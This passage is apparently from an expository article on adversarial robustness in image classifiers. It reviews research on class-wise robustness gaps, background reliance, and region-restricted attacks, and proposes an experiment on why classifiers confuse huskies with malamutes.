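Cats and dogs gained the least robustness and lost the most ordinary accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) independently reports that adversarial training widens the differences between classes. The pattern has persisted in later work. A ResNet-18 that Zhi, Yu and colleagues trained for *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) correctly classified 71.9% of ships under attack, but 21.2% of cats.

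The errors also follow similarity. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, recorded how models mislabeled attacked images in six datasets, including ImageNet. Confusion mostly ran in both directions, so if models often labeled cats as dogs, they also often labeled dogs as cats. It was common between classes that looked alike or belonged to the same broad category, and rare between categories. In STL-10, another set of ten everyday classes, models almost never confused dogs with trucks. Among house numbers, they often confused 6 with 8, which must be due to the digits' shapes, since digits have no typical background.

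Zhi and colleagues found that confusion in CIFAR-10 was concentrated among cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs. Neither shared anatomy nor shared backgrounds fully explains this cluster. Frogs and deer have very different shapes, but both often appear among greenery in photos. Horses are not in the cluster, although they resemble deer in build and also often stand on grass.

### Changing the neighbours

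*DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shows that training a class alongside similar classes makes it less robust. Lee and colleagues adversarially trained one network to distinguish cats from four other animals, and another to distinguish the same cat images from four kinds of vehicle. Cats were the least robust of the five classes in the first network and the most robust in the second, so variation among cat images cannot alone explain their weakness. In a further test with two classes at a time, a network recognised birds better when the other class was trucks than when it was deer.

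Lee and colleagues found that a class's robustness on CIFAR-10 rose with its average distance from the other classes in the network's output, but showed no clear relation to its variance. Xu and colleagues had instead explained the inequality by variation within a class. In their model, adversarial training moves the boundary towards the class with the more varied images.

They then used the result to design a training method that gives a hard class more weight and a larger perturbation budget, taking most of both from the classes that resemble it. On CIFAR-10, the worst class's accuracy under attack rose from 21.3% to 30.5%, while average accuracy under attack fell only from 49.8% to 49.1%. This suggests that the hard class's robustness depended mainly on its boundary with similar classes.

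However, replacing animals with vehicles also changes the backgrounds. Vehicles appear on roads, on water or in the sky, while cats, dogs and deer share grass and living rooms to varying degrees. Repeating the comparison with every object on the same plain background would show how much of the effect comes from the objects alone.

Tian and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are one reason some classes easily replace each other, and report that changing the background of test images made the most vulnerable class more robust. This gives some support to the background explanation, but a new background can also help by adding evidence for the right class, as the red tint did for cats, even if the old background had not caused the confusion.

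### Shared features during adversarial training

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) offer a possible reason why the remaining errors stay among similar classes. They measured how much a network uses the same features for different classes. For each class, they multiplied each feature's activation by its weight in the class score and averaged the results over attacked images of that class. This gives each class a list with one value per feature, and the cosine similarity between two classes' lists measures how much the classes share.

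On CIFAR-10, the sum of the positive similarities over all class pairs was 16.7 after ten rounds of adversarial training, 25.6 when the network was most robust and 9.0 at the end of training. Since the sum counts each of the 45 pairs twice, the average similarity was about 0.19, 0.28 and 0.10. Accuracy under attack also rose and then fell, from 36.9% to 47.8% to 42.5%. Networks with standard training shared fewer features than adversarially trained networks at their most robust.

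Wei and colleagues attribute the later decline to the training labels. A wheel raises the score for "truck" as well as "automobile", so a network trained to keep lowering the wrong scores eventually stops using wheels. It then fits the training images more closely but becomes less robust on new ones. Training with softer labels, which allow some probability for similar classes, largely prevents the decline.

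They also analyse a model with three classes, in which each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the others. The feature shared by the first two classes cancels out of the difference between their scores, as shared features do in any linear classifier, but it helps to separate both from the third. Greater use of shared features should therefore do more to prevent a dog from being classified as a truck than a husky from being classified as a malamute. This would concentrate the remaining errors on similar classes, though Wei and colleagues did not test this.

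Their evidence is also mostly a correlation over training, when much else in the network changes. Their examples are parts of objects, such as wheels, but the measure covers every feature that two classes share. Part of the rise could therefore come from shared backgrounds, especially since adversarial training often increased reliance on backgrounds in the ImageNet tests.

### Training that weakens reliance on backgrounds

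Other researchers have tried to reduce reliance on the background directly. Kirichenko and colleagues found that their Waterbirds networks had learned to recognise the birds even when they seemed to depend on the background. When tested on birds against plain grey, a network trained with a perfect correlation between bird type and background scored 94.0% on its worst group, compared with 94.7% for one trained without it. The first network's problem was how its final layer combined evidence from the bird and the background.

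They also found that the logits for a Waterbirds picture were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and for the background alone. The earlier formula for huskies and malamutes has the same structure, so it may describe real networks better than its assumptions suggest.

Their remedy, last-layer retraining, freezes the rest of the network and retrains the final layer on a small set of images in which the background does not predict the class. They report that it also reduces reliance on background and texture in large ImageNet networks, after only minutes of training on one graphics processor.

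The method needs training images that break the correlation. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) compared it with standard training on Waterbirds. When the training data included some birds on the wrong background, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 90.7%. Without those images, its worst-group accuracy was 15.1%, compared with 33.4% for standard training.

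Roder and Schweighofer avoid the problem by making such images automatically:

1. They train a small network to tell object from background in each patch of a picture, using a few hundred labelled examples.
2. They cut out the objects and fill the holes in the backgrounds with an image generator.
3. They paste the objects onto backgrounds drawn from all classes and train the classifier on the results.

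This method reached about 92% accuracy for the worst group when the original data had no birds on the wrong background. Filling the holes crudely, such as with the picture's average colour, worked almost as well as using the generator. Labels that missed part of the bird did much more harm than labels that included some background, probably because the parts they missed remained in the supposedly empty scenes.

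They also tested the method on the four dog breeds of *Spawrious*. Accuracy rose from 87.9% to 92.7% on the hard one-to-one version and from 74.9% to 85.7% on the hard many-to-many version, so reducing the network's reliance on scenery prevented a substantial share of its mistakes between breeds. On the one-to-one version, their standard ResNet-50 was far more accurate than the one Lynch and colleagues tested, which shows that differences in ordinary training can matter more than the method.

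More varied training images are not enough on their own. When Roder and Schweighofer used heavy augmentation, which blends pictures, pastes patches of one into another and alters colours, accuracy on the hard one-to-one version fell to 52.3%. Fatima and colleagues found a milder effect on ImageNet. With stronger augmentation, a ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary images rose from 76.1% to 80.3%, but its accuracy on objects in the corner of a random background fell, from 46.6% to 36.4% when the object filled a quarter of the picture. They also found that existing methods for countering spurious features helped little when the object's size and position changed.

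General-purpose models gave mixed results without retraining. CLIP scored 91.9% on the hard one-to-one version of *Spawrious* but only 60.0% on Waterbirds. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from 2025, scored about 87% on both when instructed to ignore the background, but did much worse on Waterbirds without that instruction. Roder and Schweighofer attribute the good results on dogs to the many dog pictures in these models' training data.

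### Breed swaps before and after retraining

All these methods reduce errors caused by a large, visible change of scene. None of the results above shows whether they also change which breed a model predicts after a small perturbation, so the most direct retraining evidence on the choice between huskies and malamutes is missing.

Retraining only the last layer would be a clean test because it leaves the features, and their sensitivity to each pixel, unchanged. Any difference in the size of the perturbation needed to turn a husky label into malamute must then come from the last layer's weights. An experimenter could attack the same dog photographs before and after retraining, and record the label each attack produces and the size of the smallest perturbation found.

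Given the distances in the snow example, the background explanation predicts that a classifier that stops using snow will become easier to fool on a husky in snow and harder to fool on a husky on grass. An average over all huskies could hide both changes, so the results would have to be separated by background. If the distances hardly changed in either setting, snow probably played little part in the swaps.

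Removing any difference between the breeds' usual surroundings would require swapping backgrounds between huskies and malamutes in the retraining images. Pasting the dogs into scenes from other broad classes would weaken the link between dogs and lawns but could leave that difference intact. A second network, retrained on images with backgrounds swapped within each breed, would serve as a control because its training images would contain the same traces of cutting and pasting but keep the correlation between breed and background.

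## Attacks confined to the animal or the background, and how to combine the tests

Background swaps change too much of a photograph to show which part a small perturbation exploits. Attacking one part at a time is a more direct test. The experimenter outlines the dog, lets the attack change pixels only inside the outline or only outside it, and compares how often each version makes the model classify a husky as a malamute. If attacks on the background hardly ever succeeded, the background explanation would be hard to defend. But their success would not prove it right, because a perturbation in the background may fool the model without using any association between scenery and breed.

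### How a region-restricted attack works

The experimenter turns the outline into a mask, a grid with a 1 for every pixel the attack may change and a 0 for the rest. At each step, PGD calculates the gradient as usual, multiplies its step by the mask and clips the result to the budget. The network still processes the whole photograph.

Let g be the logit gap between husky and malamute. If the gap responds linearly to the pixels, an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can reduce it by at most

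ε ( ‖∇g_A‖₁ + ‖∇g_B‖₁ )

where ∇g_A and ∇g_B are the parts of the gradient that fall on the animal and on the background. An attack on one region can use only that region's term.

Suppose the gap is 0.9, as in the opening example, and the norms are 180 for the animal and 90 for the background. These figures are invented. The table gives the reduction in the gap, and an attack succeeds when the reduction exceeds 0.9.

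| Budget | Animal only | Background only | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| 2/255 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| 3/255 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 3.18 |

Comparing the regions at a single budget can mislead, because attacks confined to either one fail at the smallest budget and succeed at the largest, where the background looks as vulnerable as the animal. Comparing the smallest budget that works in each region is safer. Here, that budget is about 1.3/255 for the animal and 2.6/255 for the background.

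Under an ℓ2 budget, the largest reduction from attacking the whole image is ε√(‖∇g_A‖₂² + ‖∇g_B‖₂²). If the two norms are 4 and 3, the whole-image attack achieves a reduction of 5ε, only a quarter more than the 4ε from attacking the animal alone. The whole-image success rate can therefore be close to the animal-only rate even when the background is fairly sensitive.

### Unequal areas, budgets and edges

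In the invented example, the animal contributes twice as much as the background. If the dog fills two thirds of the picture, the difference comes entirely from area, because pixels in the two regions are equally sensitive on average. An experimenter can correct for area by attacking the same number of pixels in each region, in patches of similar shape, and repeating the test with different patches.

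Unequal budgets cause a similar problem. In *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) allowed larger changes in the background, where people are less likely to notice them. One version of their "dual-perturbation" attack has ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 for the foreground and 20/255 for the background. If the gradient had the same ℓ1 norm in both regions, the background would supply five sixths of the reduction only because its budget is larger.

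With ℓ2 budgets of 2 for the foreground and 20 for the background, the attack reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to below 10% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The network was trained to resist perturbations with a total ℓ2 norm of 2, so the result shows that its robustness did not extend to much larger changes in the background. It does not show that the background is more vulnerable than the foreground. For these images, Tong and colleagues defined the foreground with a model that predicts where people look, so an animal's legs or tail could count as background.

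Even with an accurate outline, noise just outside a husky's ear can change the ear's apparent shape. *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning* (2026), which attacks models that learn a visual task from examples, widens its mask to include the object's boundary and shrinks it where the pixels must be unaffected by the edge. A breed experiment could use the shrunken mask for the animal and everything outside the widened mask for the background, which would exclude a strip along the outline from both regions.

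Measuring where an ordinary attack's perturbation falls is not a reliable substitute for confining the attack. An ℓ∞ attack tends to use most of its budget on nearly every pixel, and under other limits the location depends on how the attack measures distance. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) compares an ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-10 with one that uses a measure of perceptual similarity. The perceptual attack put a larger share of its changes on the background.

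### Success rates inside and outside the object

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, used attacks that changed a single pixel to any colour to compare the regions. They tested each network on 500 CIFAR-10 images or 420 ImageNet images. Their search method kept 400 candidate changes and repeatedly combined them to find better ones, without using gradients. The table gives the percentage of images for which the untargeted attack succeeded.

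| Network and dataset | Whole image | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv, CIFAR-10 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 6.2 |
| NiN, CIFAR-10 | 21.0 | 19.2 | 9.8 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 18.2 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 11.2 | 10.7 | 6.9 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

Attacks on the object succeeded more often than attacks on the background in all six networks, and attacks on the whole image seldom did much better than attacks on the object alone. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the success rates for object and background attacks add up to 59.8%, but the whole-image rate is 43.4%. If the whole-image attack succeeded on every image where either regional attack did, at least 16.4% of images were vulnerable in both regions, or about nine in ten of those vulnerable in the background.

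The comparison probably exaggerates the background's robustness. Each attack changed one pixel, but Wang and colleagues did not match the sizes of the regions it could come from, and a larger region offers more candidates. Their search also missed many successful changes. When they allowed five pixels in the background, the untargeted attack on VGG-16 succeeded on 48.2% of CIFAR-10 images. When they tried each of the nine wrong labels as a target, at least one attempt succeeded on 66.8%. For the whole image, the rates were 92.0% and 93.2%, so the untargeted search missed far more successful changes in the background.

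Their results for pairs of classes are more relevant to confusion between similar classes. When targeted attacks could change the whole image, they made VGG-16 classify dogs as cats much more easily than as ships. Most of the easy pairs remained easy when the attack could change only the object, but they were no longer noticeably easier than other pairs when it could change only the background. This suggests that similar classes are easier targets because of the object.

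However, the background attacks produced few successes. There were about 400 for VGG-16, roughly four for each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes, and about 80 for AllConv, less than one per pair. A moderate preference for similar classes would be hard to see in such small numbers. Dogs and cats are also much less alike than huskies and malamutes.

Attacks that can change every background pixel are stronger. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) describes a PGD attack that changes only pixels outside a box around the object. In all nine images tested on Inception v3, the correct class dropped out of the top ten. The sample is tiny, and some boxes left parts of the object open to attack, but the attack did not need access to most of the object.

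Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, compared the regions with random noise instead of attacks. They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with outlined objects. Their measure of a network's relative sensitivity to the object is

(a_B − a_A) / ( 2 min(ā, 1 − ā) )

where a_B is the accuracy with noise on the background, a_A is the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is the average of the two. The denominator adjusts for how well the network tolerates noise in general. Accuracies of 80% and 60%, for example, give a value of 0.33. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest values, in line with their larger background gaps. The trends were nearly the same when the noise had equal ℓ2 norms in both regions, so differences in area do not explain them.

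Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, though. In a linear approximation, it raises the logit gap as often as it lowers it, so its average effect is zero. If a region has 75,000 pixel values with equally large gradients, an attack that shifts each by a fixed amount changes the gap about 270 times as much as random noise of the same typical size. The RIVAL10 tests therefore needed conspicuous noise, with a standard deviation of at least 30/255. They measure how much a network depends on the visible information in a region. They cannot detect a change from Labrador to golden retriever, because their "dog" class includes both breeds.

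### Background perturbations without scenery

Perturbations outside the object can matter even when the background is blank. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, attacked small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. Deleting the part of the perturbation outside the object made the networks much more robust. The blank area around a digit matters because a few extra strokes there can make a 3 look like an 8.

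Borji found a similar effect with photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, including chairs, boats and sheep. He fine-tuned one ResNet-18 on full pictures, one on pictures cropped to a box around the object and one on objects cut out against a dark background. The network trained on cut-out objects was the most robust to a one-step attack and to five-step PGD. Removing the perturbation from the dark area made this network more robust still, although that area contained no scenery.

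These tests do not compare the two regions fairly. Without an attack, the network for cut-out objects was 80.3% accurate, and the one trained on full pictures was 66.9% accurate. The object filled only about 58% of its box on average, and the box about a third of the full picture, so deleting the perturbation outside the object removed much of the attack. Borji also deleted part of a finished perturbation instead of computing a new one for the object alone, and a new one could have been stronger.

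Patches placed away from an object can also affect a model's predictions about it. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) attacked YOLOv2, a network that locates and labels objects in a picture. They pasted a patch covering less than 6% of the image into a corner, where it did not touch any object of the class under attack. The patch's colours were unrestricted, so it was plainly visible. It reduced the detector's average precision, a score out of 100, from 76.0 to 55.4. White patches and patches of random noise had almost no effect, so the drop depended on the patch's pattern.

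The detector seems to have been vulnerable partly because it learned to rely on context during training. When Saha and colleagues limited how far information could spread between locations in the network, the attack had no effect, but the detector also became much less accurate on ordinary pictures. When they instead trained it on pictures with objects pasted into unrelated scenes, the loss from an attack fell from 20.6 points to 5.3, and for dogs from 19.1 points to 5.3.

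*Attack Anything* (2024) goes further and replaces the whole background with an optimised pattern, which makes detectors miss objects that have not themselves been altered. But missing a dog is a different error from naming the wrong breed, and replacing the background changes the image far more than the perturbations that cause most breed swaps.

### Location, content and training cause

A perturbation's location is the set of pixels it changes, and its content is the features it strengthens or weakens in the network. A separate question is what in the training data caused the network to associate those features with a breed. The following hypothetical perturbations all push the network towards "malamute".

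| Perturbation | Location | Content | Training cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint fur pattern in the sky | Background | Coat | Malamutes have similar fur |
| Snow-like texture on a lawn | Background | Snow | More malamutes than huskies appear in snow |
| Snow-like texture on a lawn | Background | White, grainy surface | Malamutes have pale fur |
| Faint straps across the chest | Animal | Harness | More malamutes than huskies wear harnesses |

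Fur-like noise in the sky beside the dog can count as evidence of fur because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. Many such networks then average the results over the picture before computing the class scores, which discards most of the information about where a pattern was.

The two snow-like perturbations could be identical, although one network's response comes from scenery and the other's from the dogs' coats. Even someone who recognised the pattern as snow could not tell these cases apart without changing the training data.

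The content is easier to investigate than the cause. An experimenter could add only the background part of the perturbation to a photograph and record which of the network's internal features change. If people had already sorted those features into animal and background, as in the *Salient ImageNet* audit, the experimenter could compare the two groups' contributions to the logit gap. This comparison would not work well if the perturbation changed hundreds of features slightly, as the superposition account predicts.

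### Heat maps

Attribution heat maps highlight the parts of a picture that contributed most to a network's answer. Grad-CAM, a common method, weights each channel of a late layer's activity by the average gradient of the class score, adds up the channels, keeps the positive values and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. In a ResNet-50, the map before enlargement usually has only 7 by 7 cells, too few to follow the outline of an ear.

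A more serious problem for breed swaps is that the usual map is computed for only one class's score. A map for "husky" can highlight the muzzle because the muzzle helps identify a dog, even if it doesn't help distinguish huskies from malamutes. A map of the difference between the husky and malamute logits would be more relevant, but it would have to keep the negative values, which show evidence for the malamute.

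Heat maps can also miss differences that other tests detect. The networks that Moayeri, Pope and colleagues tested differed widely in their relative sensitivity to noise on the object, but their Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the objects about equally on average. Saha and colleagues found that, in a picture of three boats, the map for one detected boat highlighted all three. Averaging the gradient over the picture had removed the information about which boat was responsible for the detection.

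Comparing maps before and after an attack does not avoid these problems. Heidarizadeh and colleagues designed an attack that directly changes heat maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a class score back through the layers to the pixels. In one example, the attack moved the highlighted area from a car to the person inside, and the label changed from "vehicle" to "clothes". The attack's objective was to produce such a map, even though the map looks like an explanation of the error.

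This attack also needed larger perturbations than DeepFool. Within a broad group, such as birds, the perturbations from its smallest version averaged 1.27% of the image's ℓ2 norm, more than six times DeepFool's average. A minimal attack therefore may not exploit the regions that make the clearest explanation. Heat maps can suggest cues to test, such as a harness, but they are weak evidence of why a perturbation worked.

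### A combined diagnosis

The tests complement one another, so the most informative experiment would apply them to the same classifier and the same photographs. For huskies and malamutes, it could have five steps:

1. Attack correctly labelled huskies without a target and count the new labels. Compare malamute's share with the chance rate of 1 in 999, and with its share after random noise.
2. Paste huskies into malamute scenes and measure the change in the logit gap. Paste other copies into new husky scenes to measure the effect of pasting itself.
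3. Run attacks aimed at "malamute" on the whole image, on the animal and on an equal area of background, at several budgets.
4. Retrain the network on images in which each kind of scene is equally common for both breeds. Train a control network on images with the same amount of cutting and pasting but the original correlation, and train each version several times.
5. Repeat the first three steps on the retrained networks.

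The first step shows whether there is a preference for malamute to explain. The second shows whether the network uses scenery to separate the breeds, and the third shows whether small changes in each region are enough to change the prediction. Only the comparison between retrained networks can show how much of the preference depends on the correlation between breed and scenery.

| Result | What it would support |
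|---|---|
| New scenes barely change the gap, and balancing barely changes the attacks | Scenery matters little for this pair |
| New scenes change the gap, but balancing barely changes the attacks | The network uses scenery, but small perturbations do not depend on it |
| Balancing makes background attacks less successful, but not whole-image attacks | The correlation gave attacks an additional route |
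| Balancing makes both less successful | Many of the breed swaps depended on the correlation |
| The control network changes as much as the balanced one | Pasting or retraining caused the change |

The repeated count in step 5 matters because a background correlation could influence which breed the attacks produce without affecting how often they succeed. If untargeted attacks produced "malamute" on the original network but "Eskimo dog" on the balanced one, the background would have helped determine the predicted breed. If they still produced "malamute" most often, the resemblance between the animals would be the better explanation, although shared non-robust patterns could also produce that result.

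### A worked example

The success rates below are invented. They are for attacks meant to make a classifier label a husky as a malamute, all with the same perturbation budget and equal areas of animal and background.

| Training data | Whole image | Animal only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds correlated with breed | 80% | 60% | 45% |
| Backgrounds balanced across breeds | 78% | 62% | 20% |

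The second row shows that balancing the backgrounds reduced the success of background attacks by 25 points, so the correlation was responsible for much of that vulnerability. But balancing reduced the success of whole-image attacks by only 2 points. The correlation provided an additional way to change the prediction from husky to malamute, which the whole-image attack did not need. Someone who tested only the first network might wrongly conclude that background correlations explain more than half of the breed swaps, since 45 is more than half of 80.

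The first row already gives some evidence of this. A thorough enough whole-image attack succeeds on every photograph where an attack on one region does. The success rates for the two regions add up to 105%, compared with 80% for the whole image, so attacking either region alone was enough in at least 25% of the photographs. Those photographs would still be vulnerable through the animal if the route through the background were removed.

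The background attacks in the remaining 20% may have worked by adding fur-like patterns beside the dog, which would not require a correlation between breed and scene. They could also have exploited a cue that the balancing missed, such as sleds that appear more often with one breed.

With 500 photographs for each network, the standard error of the difference between 80% and 78% would be about 2.6 points if the samples were independent, so the true change could be zero. The fall from 45% to 20% is far too large to be due to chance. The experimenter should again report results for huskies in snow and huskies on grass separately.

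If whole-image success had instead fallen from 80% to 56%, with success rates of 52% for attacks confined to the animal and 20% for those confined to the background, the correlation would have been necessary for many of the successful attacks at that budget.

The choice of budget matters in the original example too. In the linear calculation above, suppose balancing reduced the background's gradient norm from 90 to 40 and left everything else unchanged. The smallest successful whole-image budget would rise from 0.85/255 to 1.04/255, an increase of almost a quarter. An experiment with a budget of 2/255 would show no difference, because the attack would succeed on both networks.
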